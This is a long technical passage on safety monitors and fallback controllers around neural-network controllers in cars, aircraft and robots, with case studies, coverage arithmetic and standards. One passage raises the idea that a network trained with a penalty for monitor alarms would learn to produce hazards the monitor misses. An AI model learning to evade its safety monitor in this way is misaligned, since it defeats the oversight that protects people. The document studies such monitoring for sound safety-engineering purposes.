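| Processing the reading and checking the command | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| Switching to the backup's output | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| Building up brake force | 0.25 s | 5 m |
| Total | 0.45 s | 9 m |

The car travels 9 metres before the brakes take effect and another 33.3 metres while braking, so it needs 42.3 metres to stop. The network could also accelerate the car during the delay. If it does so at 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 45.6 metres.

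Delay also lowers the highest speed from which the car can stop in time. At 40 metres from the truck, that speed is 21.9 metres per second with no delay and 19.4 with a delay of 0.45 seconds. Adding another second, like the pause Uber built into its test vehicle, lowers it to 14.9.

Delay matters more for an unstable machine, because its error grows by a constant factor in each unit of time. If a pole has its weight 40 centimetres above the pivot, a small lean grows at a rate of about 5 per second, so in 0.1 seconds it can grow by a factor of e^0.5, or 1.65. With that delay, the monitor has to switch at about 61% of the largest lean from which the backup could recover without delay. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it has to switch at 22%.

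Switching early also takes control from a pilot or network that might have corrected the error. To measure how late Auto GCAS should take over, engineers had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds in a 1995 study and pull up when they felt they had to. Hobbs and colleagues report that the resulting criterion does not count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it starts within the last 1.5 seconds in which it can still succeed.

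An early switch can also leave the backup with better options. Biondi and colleagues point out that the backup may be able to keep the machine working if the problem is detected early, but may only be able to bring it to a safe halt if the detection comes late. A car that detects the truck at 100 metres can look for a gap in the next lane, but at 43 metres it can only brake.

### Why rapid switching can make a stable system unstable

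Suppose a machine has a position error p and a speed error s, measured in suitable units, and two controllers that change them on every pass as follows:

Controller A: p becomes 0.5p + 2s, and s becomes 0.5s

Controller B: p becomes 0.5p, and s becomes 2p + 0.5s

Either controller, used alone, brings both errors to zero. Starting from p = 0 and s = 1, controller A first raises the position error to 2, but after four passes that error is down to 1 and still falling. If the controllers alternate, the speed error is 4.25 after two passes and 19 after four. This happens because each controller temporarily increases one error before bringing both to zero. The switch comes exactly when that error has grown, so the next controller starts from the larger error and increases the other one.

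Keeping each controller in charge for at least five passes at a time fixes this. The combined error (the square root of p² + s²) at the end of each stay is then at most 63% of its starting value, so the system settles no matter how many times it switches.

In a Simplex system, only the backup can have a minimum stay, because nobody has proved that the network is stable and the monitor must be free to interrupt it at any time. Separate thresholds for switching to the backup and returning to the network give more protection. The pendulum's monitor uses thresholds of 1 and 0.1. As long as it catches every excursion at 1, the network cannot drive the state any further, although a bad network could make the pendulum swing between the thresholds forever.

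With a single threshold, even a system that stays within its limits can switch between the main controller and the backup on almost every pass, which is called chatter. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make the ride unpleasant, for instance in a car whose only intervention is full braking.

Blending mixes the two controllers' commands, giving the backup more weight as the state nears the boundary. This smooths the handover, but a mixture of two safe commands is not always safe. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, the averaged command steers the machine straight into it. The monitor therefore has to check the mixed command, and the backup needs full control by the time the machine reaches the boundary.

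### Taking over completely or changing as little as possible

The barrier-function filter described earlier avoids the abrupt switch by changing the network's command as little as safety allows. Its output varies smoothly, but Hobbs and colleagues note that the filter adds complexity and generally takes more computation than a switch.

How much control to leave to the network depends on what is wrong with it. If it drives well but a little too fast, a small correction fixes the speed and preserves the rest. If it has missed a truck, its steering, speed and choice of lane are all based on the same error, and the filter corrects them only where they break one of the filter's rules. A full takeover removes the network's influence, but the backup then has to drive without any help from the network.

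Auto GCAS takes full control and flies one fixed manoeuvre, which on the F-16 is a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. A calculated path might disturb the flight less, but engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance. Pilots also recognised the manoeuvre from their training, which helped them trust the system.

### Where it is safe to stop

Stopping is an ideal backup for a rover in a corridor because it takes little computation, a stationary rover rarely hurts anyone, and the rover can wait for a person to come.

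A fixed-wing aircraft needs speed to stay up, so it cannot stop in the air. Hobbs and colleagues describe substitutes for stopping, such as a circle that an aircraft can keep flying or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. A circle is only safe while the fuel lasts and the airspace stays clear, so the aircraft still has to land. A small drone can hover, but only until its battery runs down.

A backup can stop a car almost anywhere, but stopping to avoid one collision may cause another. Suppose the car halts in a motorway lane just beyond a bend, where following drivers first see it from 100 metres. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 120 metres to stop, and so hits the car at 15.5 metres per second. A safer backup would drive on to the hard shoulder, but it would have to find the lane markings, check for traffic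 and steer, which may require some of the perception that the monitor has just rejected.

### A main plan that always leaves the fallback open

If the backup cannot use the network's perception, the main controller must never take the machine to a place where the backup would need that perception. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone built this requirement into the main controller in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023). In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again.

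On every pass, the controller computes a main plan and a fallback plan. The main plan uses the network's estimate of the machine's position. The fallback plan may react only to measurements that remain accurate if the network fails, such as speed. It must end in a recovery set, a set of states in which the machine can stay safe without the network, and it must work for every true position within a fixed error of the estimate. Both plans must begin with the same command, so that after carrying it out, the machine can still follow the rest of the fallback plan if the network has failed.

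Sinha and colleagues first simulated a drone that uses vision to find its position. When the vision failed during a landing, the drone crashed under a standard controller but climbed away under the fallback-safe one. In a second test, the fallback was to land, and the drone had to cross a road where landing was unsafe. It kept a landing spot on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a plan that reached the far side. With a comparison controller that looked for a fallback only after the failure, the drone came down on the road. These tests assumed a monitor that detected every failure immediately.

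The third test replaced the perfect monitor with a real one. In the X-Plane flight simulator, a network used camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centre line. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the line. The network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the test runs added rain, snow and darkness. An error of more than 1.3 metres in position or 7 degrees in heading counted as a perception fault, and the fallback was to brake to a stop.

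The monitor used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image. Sinha and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold from the reconstruction error at the first fault in each calibration run that had one. With 99 such faults and a permitted miss rate of 10%, for example, the threshold would be the tenth-lowest error. By the earlier ranking argument, a new fault's error falls below that threshold at most 10% of the time. Using one error per run avoids the problem that neighbouring video frames resemble each other.

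The monitor was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900 others. With a risk tolerance of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. In over 80% of the runs where the fallback triggered, the aircraft would have left the runway without it. The monitor almost never stopped an aircraft whose perception was still within the error limits, even at a tolerance of 5%.

The result is strong for a monitor calibrated on so little data, but the test runs came from the same mix of weather as the calibration runs, and the guarantee weakens if conditions change. The guarantee also requires recorded faults, at least ten for a tolerance of 10% and at least 1,000 for 0.1%. It holds even if the autoencoder is poor. If the network often failed on ordinary-looking images, the threshold would drop until the aircraft stopped on ordinary runs too. The system also cannot return to normal operation, a problem Sinha and colleagues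 leave to future work.

### Slowing down before stopping

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing system from Collins Aerospace that tries to avoid unnecessary stops, because an aircraft standing on a runway is in the way of others. As in Sinha and colleagues' test, a network finds the centre line in camera images. Collins Aerospace built the demonstration on Deep Taxi, a Boeing platform for autonomous taxiing.

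The backup has three commands: normal, slow and halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. An aircraft that brakes at 2 metres per second squared from 10 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop, and if it is pointing 5 degrees off course, it drifts 2.2 metres sideways as it brakes. From 5 metres per second, it needs 6.3 metres and drifts about half a metre. The system chooses a command based on the aircraft's current and predicted distances from the centre line.

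Three monitors estimate that distance without the network. One adds up GPS velocity readings. Another locates the painted line with conventional image processing, and its result can also reset the GPS estimate. If neither is available, a third adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors, starting from the last good estimate. A selector continually chooses the monitor with the smallest expected error. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, which helps determine when the aircraft may return to normal operation after slowing or halting. The team generated the selector and the switching logic, along with a proof that they are correct, from formal specifications.

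To provoke errors, Cofer's team trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and had it taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it taxi at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but doesn't give the number of runs, the share of errors caught or the number of needless stops. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but it is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle a well-trained network that is wrong once in a million images, because a badly trained network makes frequent and persistent errors for them to detect.

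The design followed a 2017 standard for unmanned aircraft from the standards body ASTM, and Cofer hoped that such a standard would let manufacturers improve a network without recertifying the whole aircraft. The next edition (ASTM, 2021) has appendices with worked examples, including a machine-learning autopilot and the timing of a switch. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies the idea to landing, using a network that estimates its own error for each runway feature it finds. Those estimates are calibrated, so they are useful on average, but the network can still make a confident mistake.

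NASA has used flight tests to study how to choose a backup. Ancel (2024) describes a system that tracks hazards such as the loss of navigation or of the control link, ranks the available responses and triggers one, either automatically or through the pilot. This suits an aircraft better than a single fixed backup, because the best response to a lost link may be the wrong one near a building. However, engineers also have to verify the ranking, which can be wrong.

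### Cars with a separate checker

Several companies now describe cars in which one system drives and another checks it. Mobileye calls its version Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The primary is a complete driving system that proposes a path. The guardian only checks whether that path is valid. If it is not, the car follows the fallback, a second complete driving system.

Mobileye designed the scheme for decisions where a vote has no clear meaning. If three systems propose turning left, turning right and going straight on, there is no majority. For a yes-or-no decision such as braking, the scheme gives the same result as a majority of three. Letting any one of the three sensors trigger braking would be more cautious, but according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025), it would triple the number of unnecessary stops.

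The scheme fails if the primary and the guardian are both wrong, or if the guardian rejects the path and the fallback is wrong. If each of the three fails independently with probability ε, these cases add up to

3ε² − 2ε³

This is the formula for a majority vote among three networks, and a theorem in Mobileye's investor slides also puts the error on the order of ε². The theorem requires independent failures, so the scheme has the same weakness as voting. If the primary misses an overturned truck and the guardian accepts the path, the car never uses the fallback, even if the fallback has detected the truck. The fallback is a full driving system, so it can keep the car moving, but it is harder to verify than a Simplex backup that only brakes. Mobileye plans to run its own robotaxis on a system whose sensing channels check one another, according to Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service,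 Taking on Waymo and Tesla*.

NVIDIA's driving software, which debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, is closer to the original Simplex idea. NVIDIA describes an end-to-end AI system that does the main driving and a "parallel classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and limits. According to NVIDIA's product page, the safety stack has its own perception and planning and is certified for safety. Separate perception could catch a truck that the AI system has missed. These descriptions leave open whether the two systems use the same sensors and which one prevails when only the safety stack detects an obstacle.

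Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) introduced a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths proposed by a generative model. Waymo (2026) later described this layer as an "AI-based safety system" that monitors every proposed path. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, said Waymo uses it because even the best AI models still hallucinate.

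For the same reason, how many of the driving model's errors an AI-based checker catches depends on what the two share, such as sensors, training data and a common parent model. Waymo's short descriptions leave that unclear, along with what the car does after the layer rejects a path. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, notes that the company published the first account to build trust after its cars had been in several deadly incidents with pets.

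All three companies describe the architecture but not its results. To judge a checker, an outsider would need to know how often it rejects a path, how often those rejections are correct, and how often it accepts a path that leads to a collision.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing the Simplex architecture around systems that contain large general-purpose models. These models would assist with perception and planning without controlling the machine directly, and would report "unknown" when their assumptions no longer hold. NVIDIA already runs such a model, which links vision and language to driving actions, in its main driving system.

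### When the fallback does the harm

The clearest case of a harmful fallback involved a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company that General Motors owned. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

According to Cruise's recall report, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was supposed to clear the lane after a side impact, which is sensible if nobody is under the car. A backup that only stopped the car would have been safer here, but in other crashes it would leave the car standing in traffic. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision.

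Like normal driving, the pull-over manoeuvre needed a correct picture of the scene, but it started after an event that had made the picture unreliable. A check on the manoeuvre might have helped, such as a rule that the car may not move after hitting a person until someone confirms that the way is clear.

Stopping can block traffic when many cars do it at once. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked the streets. Cruise blamed an overloaded mobile network, which had delayed its contact with the cars. During a power cut in the same city on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars held up traffic at traffic lights that had gone out. Waymo said its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that these requests had piled up.

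Both fallbacks depended on a resource that many cars share, so a test with one car would never show the delay when many need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, at random moments, and each answer takes a worker 30 seconds. Ten workers can just about keep up. If a power cut makes 200 cars ask in the same minute, the last one waits about ten minutes, possibly in front of a fire engine.

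Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. Its fallback, an automatic pull-up, must not start during a landing or aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow for it, or if a subsystem it relies on has failed. Otherwise, a navigation fault could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or switch the system off. The designers accepted that each of these exceptions leaves some crashes unprevented, because a wrong pull-up can itself cause a crash.

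## How much safety a monitor adds

A monitor improves safety if the machine has fewer accidents with it than without it, counting any that the monitor causes. Coverage is the share of would-be accidents that the monitor prevents. The false-alarm rate is how often it intervenes when the main controller would have stayed safe, and the residual accident rate is how often accidents happen with the monitor running. Suppose a fleet of cars would crash 50 times in a million kilometres without monitors. If the monitors prevent 40 of these crashes but cause one by braking needlessly, coverage is 0.8 and the residual rate is 11 crashes per million kilometres.

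A hazard counts towards coverage only if the monitor detects it and prevents the accident, but many studies of perception monitors measure only detection. Ferreira and colleagues list common measures such as recall, the share of wrong outputs that the monitor rejects. They also warn that accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much rarer than the other. For example, if a car meets one hazard in 10,000 hours and its monitor runs ten times a second, the monitor makes 360 million checks per hazard, so a monitor that never intervened would be almost perfectly accurate.

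*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) measures safety gain by comparing the monitored system with the unmonitored one, and residual hazard by comparing the monitored system with an ideal one. The safety gain is negative if the monitor does more harm than good. A third measure, the availability cost, is the performance that the system loses because of the monitor. Safety gain means little without the availability cost because, as *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out, a monitor that warns on every input makes a network safe but also makes it perform badly.

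### Why coverage depends on the network

If the monitor causes no accidents itself, the definition of coverage gives

accident rate = rate without the monitor × (1 − coverage)

If this formula holds, it makes testing much easier. Suppose the target is at most one accident in 100 million hours. To show this directly with 95% confidence, engineers need about 300 million hours of driving without an accident. With the formula, they could instead show that the network creates a hazard at most once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor misses at most one hazard in 10,000. Showing each with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 hours of driving without a hazard and 30,000 simulated hazards without a miss. After retraining the network, they would repeat only the driving.

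Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this reasoning "illusory". A monitor handles some hazards better than others, so its coverage depends on which ones the network creates. Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of crashes from easy hazards, such as a parked car straight ahead, and 20% of crashes from hard ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. The table shows invented figures per 100 kilometres for three versions of a network.

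| Network | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Crashes prevented | Coverage | Crashes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40 | 10 | 38 | 0.76 | 12 |
| Fewer easy hazards | 10 | 10 | 11 | 0.55 | 9 |
| Fewer easy hazards, more hard ones | 15 | 14 | 16.3 | 0.56 | 12.7 |

Both later versions are safer than the early one without the monitor, and both reduce its coverage. With the monitor, one of them makes the car safer and the other makes it more dangerous. If the network creates hazards of type i at a rate rᵢ and the monitor prevents a share cᵢ of the resulting crashes, the residual rate is

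Σ rᵢ(1 − cᵢ)

Retraining changes the rates rᵢ. The sum can rise only if at least one rate rises, so a fall in coverage is harmless by itself. Retraining can be dangerous if the network creates fewer hazards overall but more of the kind that the monitor handles badly. For example, a network might learn to brake for parked cars but also to drive faster past pedestrians.

### The driving-simulator study

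Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this happens with an actual network. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and trained a single network by trial and error to do everything from perception to control. They saved the network at five stages of training.

The monitor used a simulated lidar, which the network did not use, and processed its data without machine learning. It compared two consecutive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching each object ahead, and triggered emergency braking if an object was too close for that speed.

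Each test trip started at one of 150 places in a simulated town and led through 15 others. The researchers ran every trip in four traffic conditions, with four random variations of each, for a total of 2,400 scenarios per network. The default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other conditions doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

The network first drove each scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the same driving with the monitor active, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without this restriction, an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the researchers would have counted a crash as prevented even though the monitor had not detected it. Two seconds is a reasonable limit because at its top speed of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s),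 the car covers about 28 metres in that time and needs 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s².

More training did not always reduce crashes. In default traffic, the network crashed 0.95 times per kilometre at stage 1 and 0.50 times at stage 2. The crash rate then rose before falling to 0.29 at stage 5. The table compares stages 2 and 5, the network's two best versions.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor | Change with the monitor |
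|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 | +4% |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 | +14% |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 | +18% |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 | +14% |

The monitor reduced crashes for every version of the network. The stage 5 network alone drove better than the stage 2 network in all four conditions, but when both had the monitor, stage 5 crashed more often. With twice as many vehicles, stage 5 crashed 26% less often than stage 2 without the monitor and 18% more often with it.

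Relying on an old coverage figure can lead engineers to underestimate the crash rate. If they had applied the coverage measured at stage 2 to the stage 5 network, they would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four conditions, 39% below the measured rate of 0.174.

Terrosi and colleagues give no margins of error. Each figure in the table comes from 600 runs, so from at most 600 crashes. The fall in coverage is still far too large to be chance, but the rise in crashes is less certain. The 4% rise in crashes in default traffic could come from rounding alone, and the 18% rise is only about 1.6 times its standard error. Crashes rose in all four conditions, which makes chance less likely, but the conditions share the same routes and so are not fully independent.

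The network was also very immature. Even at stage 5 it crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in default traffic, so its hazards may have been very different from those of a car that meets one only once in thousands of hours. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. They suggest repeating the training and using better-trained networks. Nobody appears to have published a replication.

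The test could not show crashes the monitor might cause, because the monitor could brake only when a crash was already about to happen. On a real road, a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. A better network could make needless braking more common if it learned bold manoeuvres it could complete safely but which still triggered emergency braking.

Another untested possibility is to train the network with a penalty for each alarm the monitor raises. The network would then learn to avoid the hazards that the monitor can detect, so the remaining hazards would tend to be ones the monitor misses. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether this would reduce coverage further.

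They conclude that engineers have to test the network and the monitor together every time the network changes. Engineers might save some work by measuring coverage separately for each type of hazard, then updating only the rates rᵢ after retraining. This would work only if the types were narrow enough. "Pedestrian ahead" is too broad, because one network may fail with pedestrians in plain view and another only with those hidden until the last second.

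### False alarms per hour

The monitor in the simulator had a false-alarm rate of about 0.005 per step. At ten steps a second, or 36,000 an hour, that is about 180 false alarms an hour if each step counts separately, or about 18 if each alarm lasts a second. Across all the networks and traffic conditions, the rate ranged from 0.004 to 0.010 per step, or 144 to 360 false alarms an hour if each step counts separately.

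These figures may overstate the number of needless interventions, because Terrosi and colleagues counted any alarm more than two seconds before a crash as false, even if it was a correct early warning. At stage 5 in default traffic, the network drove about 3.4 kilometres per crash, which takes four minutes at top speed, or about 2,500 steps. The false-alarm rate was 0.006, so about 15 of those steps were false alarms. If the alarm before each crash started 1.5 seconds before the two-second window, those early steps would account for all the false alarms.

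False alarms become more important as the network improves. Let r be the rate of hazards that would lead to a crash without the monitor, c the coverage, f the rate of false alarms and q the probability that a false alarm causes a crash. The full accident rate is then

r(1 − c) + fq

The monitor makes the car safer only if rc is greater than fq. Suppose the monitor raises 18 false alarms an hour, and one in a million causes a crash. It causes 1.8 crashes per 100,000 hours. If the network creates a hazard once in 10,000 hours and coverage is 0.57, the monitor prevents 5.7 crashes in the same time, so the car is safer with it. If a better network creates a hazard only once in 100,000 hours, the same monitor prevents 0.57 crashes and still causes 1.8, so the car would be safer without it, even though coverage has not changed.

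### A monitor that might be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case where engineers can multiply two separate figures. The work grew out of the difficulty of assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim they contain no errors, so it was only required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (situations in which it has to act). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

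As with networks that vote, the probability that two complex systems both fail depends partly on a covariance, which engineers rarely know. Littlewood and Rushby avoid needing it by estimating the probability that the simple system can fail at all, rather than how often it fails. They call a system perfect if it would never fail, however long it operated.

Let p_A be the probability that the complex system A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple system B is imperfect. The whole installation fails only if both systems fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

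P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

The right-hand side equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × p_B. Imperfection belongs to B as a whole and is the same on every demand, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this one. The conditional probability is therefore simply p_A, and

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The same step would not work with "B fails" in place of "B is imperfect", because a failure of B suggests that the present demand is hard, which makes a failure of A more likely. The bound is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

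If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for causes that could defeat both systems, such as a mistake in the safety requirements:

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

If C is also one in 100,000, the total is about two in 100,000. Improving p_A and p_B to one in 10,000 each would reduce their product to one in 100 million, but C would keep the total slightly above one in 100,000. British assessors often refuse to accept claimed probabilities below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, because some doubt always remains about its basic assumptions.

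Random testing can support a p_A as low as about one in 10,000. Littlewood and Rushby consider a p_B between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for a very simple system with a formal proof. A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim that B is perfect, and engineers then have to replace it.

Assessors do not know the exact values of p_A and p_B, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails a test, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both systems. A rule by Littlewood and Povyakalo allows for this by multiplying the claimed bounds and adding the doubts. Assessors who are 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident of the same for p_B can be 85% confident that the joint probability is below one in 100 million. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach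 to a second system that is only "quasi-perfect".

A similar bound holds for a monitor that watches a main controller continuously. The rate of undetected failures is at most

M + F_A × p_B

where F_A is the main controller's failure rate and M is the rate of failures from anything the two share, such as a sensor. Suppose a network creates a hazard once in 10,000 hours and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect. The product is one undetected hazard in 10 million hours. As with the shared causes of missed obstacles described earlier, M can easily be larger than this product.

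A perfect monitor would solve the problem that Terrosi and colleagues found. It would detect every hazard it is meant to detect, so its coverage could not fall when the network started to create different ones. After retraining, engineers would need to measure only the new F_A.

However, the product is an average over all the monitors that the same development process might have produced. Any particular monitor is either perfect or flawed, and every car with the same software has the same flaws. In the example, there is a 99.9% chance that the monitor's own errors never cause an accident in the fleet, and a 0.1% chance that they let through up to one hazard per 10,000 hours.

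Littlewood and Rushby apply a similar calculation to false alarms, which only the monitor can cause in this arrangement. If a false alarm would have serious consequences, the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could cause one (p_B for false alarms) may need to be as low as one in a million. About one in 1,000 can be enough if tests show that even a flawed monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

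### What a perfect monitor can miss

A monitor checks a measurable condition that stands in for a real danger, and a perfect monitor is only one that checks that condition without error. Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the difference with American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls on 12 May 1997. A monitor on board treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The stalled aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as its designers intended, triggered an automatic reset that blanked the instrument displays for a while as the pilots were trying to recover.

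On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel transfers was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this rule to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which would have revealed the problem much earlier with little risk of false alarms.

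They conclude that the match between a condition and the danger it stands for cannot be perfect. It varies from one situation to the next and depends on fallible sensors, so engineers have to measure how reliable it is. If m is the share of hazards that the chosen condition fails to reveal in time, the residual rate is at most

F_A × (p_B + m)

For a monitor that detects obstacles with a sensor, m is likely to be much larger than p_B. At stage 5 in default traffic, the simulator's monitor failed to prevent 43% of crashes. If its software had no errors, m would account for all of those failures, and proving the software correct would have prevented none of them. The value of m also depends on which hazards the network creates, and perfect software would not remove that dependence.

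Littlewood and Rushby's argument therefore suits a monitor that can measure the danger almost directly, such as one that checks the airport robot's speed against a limit or keeps a running total of a morphine pump's recent doses. The argument gives much less support to a monitor that has to find pedestrians in traffic, however simple its software is.

### Claims that a safety case has to support

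A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Winther and Fredriksen consider a system in which an AI component replaces an existing controller, which stays on as the backup. If there is no separate safety system, they say the safety case must support these claims:

1. The monitor detects when the system is outside its defined bounds and hands control to the backup before the system becomes unsafe.
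2. The backup can keep the system out of unsafe states once it has control.
3. Neither the AI component nor the monitor can make the backup fail.

Winther and Fredriksen expect existing control theory, such as barrier functions, to support the claims about the monitor and the backup. Engineers already have to show that nothing can disable an ordinary safety system, so they can use the same methods for the third claim. The rover's hypervisor, for example, keeps the network's software from overwriting the backup's memory.

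If the machine also has a separate, proven safety system, the safety case only has to show that the AI component and the monitor cannot affect that system.

Winther and Fredriksen say it does not matter whether the AI component keeps learning during operation, because the monitor treats it as a black box. They and Terrosi and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to conflict. If the first two claims hold in every state the machine can reach, coverage is complete whatever the network does, so retraining cannot reduce it. The monitor in the simulator did not meet that standard, since many crashes happened despite it. Most monitors for cars will also fall short, because no sensor detects every obstacle in time. Their designers can at best show that the claims hold most of the time, and how often they hold depends on the network.

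### What the standards accept

The most specific standard for this arrangement is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which ASTM lists as active. It covers unmanned aircraft and may also apply to some aspects of crewed ones. The standard allows an unproven main controller if the monitor, the switch, the backup and the component that checks their input data meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires.

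In the standard, "coverage" means a set of operating conditions, not a probability. It is the overlap between the conditions in which the monitors can reliably detect misbehaviour and those in which the backups can reliably keep the aircraft safe. For a car, suppose the monitor can detect obstacles up to 60 metres away in clear weather, and the backup can brake at 6 metres per second squared on a dry road after a delay of 0.3 seconds. The coverage is then clear weather on dry roads at speeds up to about 25 metres per second, the highest speed from which the car can stop within 60 metres.

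The designer must ensure that the system operates only within this coverage. On that condition, ASTM allows upgrades to the main controller after certification, with as few changes to the approval as possible. This is consistent with the simulator study if the monitor and the backup work throughout this coverage. If engineers have defined this coverage too broadly, an upgraded network may create hazards where the monitor or the backup doesn't work, and nobody would have to repeat the test that could reveal them.

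ASTM sets no limit on false alarms. It advises designers to state an acceptable rate in the specification of the larger system, and tells them not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed main controller. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include employees of Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, explain the reasoning behind the revised standard. Their involvement shows interest from regulators and manufacturers, but the standard does not amount to regulatory approval. ASTM noted in 2021 that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such controllers.

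According to Littlewood and Rushby, guidelines for ordinary aircraft software already suggest that a system needing Level A assurance, the strictest level, can combine a main channel developed to the less demanding Level C with a Level A monitor.

For other industries, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes methods for using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that an AI controls. It also covers using AI inside a safety function and using AI to design one. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

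Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. Its scope still includes conventional safety functions around AI. The part with the examples was still a committee draft in spring 2026, and its comment period closed on 11 April.

Carmakers also have ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles that ISO published in December 2024. It supplements the standards on faults and functional insufficiencies.

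The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has proposed that applicants first document the network's training, test the trained network and provide measurable guarantees of how well it handles new data. If an applicant decides that this evidence and the explanations of the network's behaviour are insufficient, the system needs additional protection, which could include a monitor. ASTM's standard, by contrast, allows a main controller for which no such evidence exists, so nearly all of the safety argument depends on the monitor and the backup.
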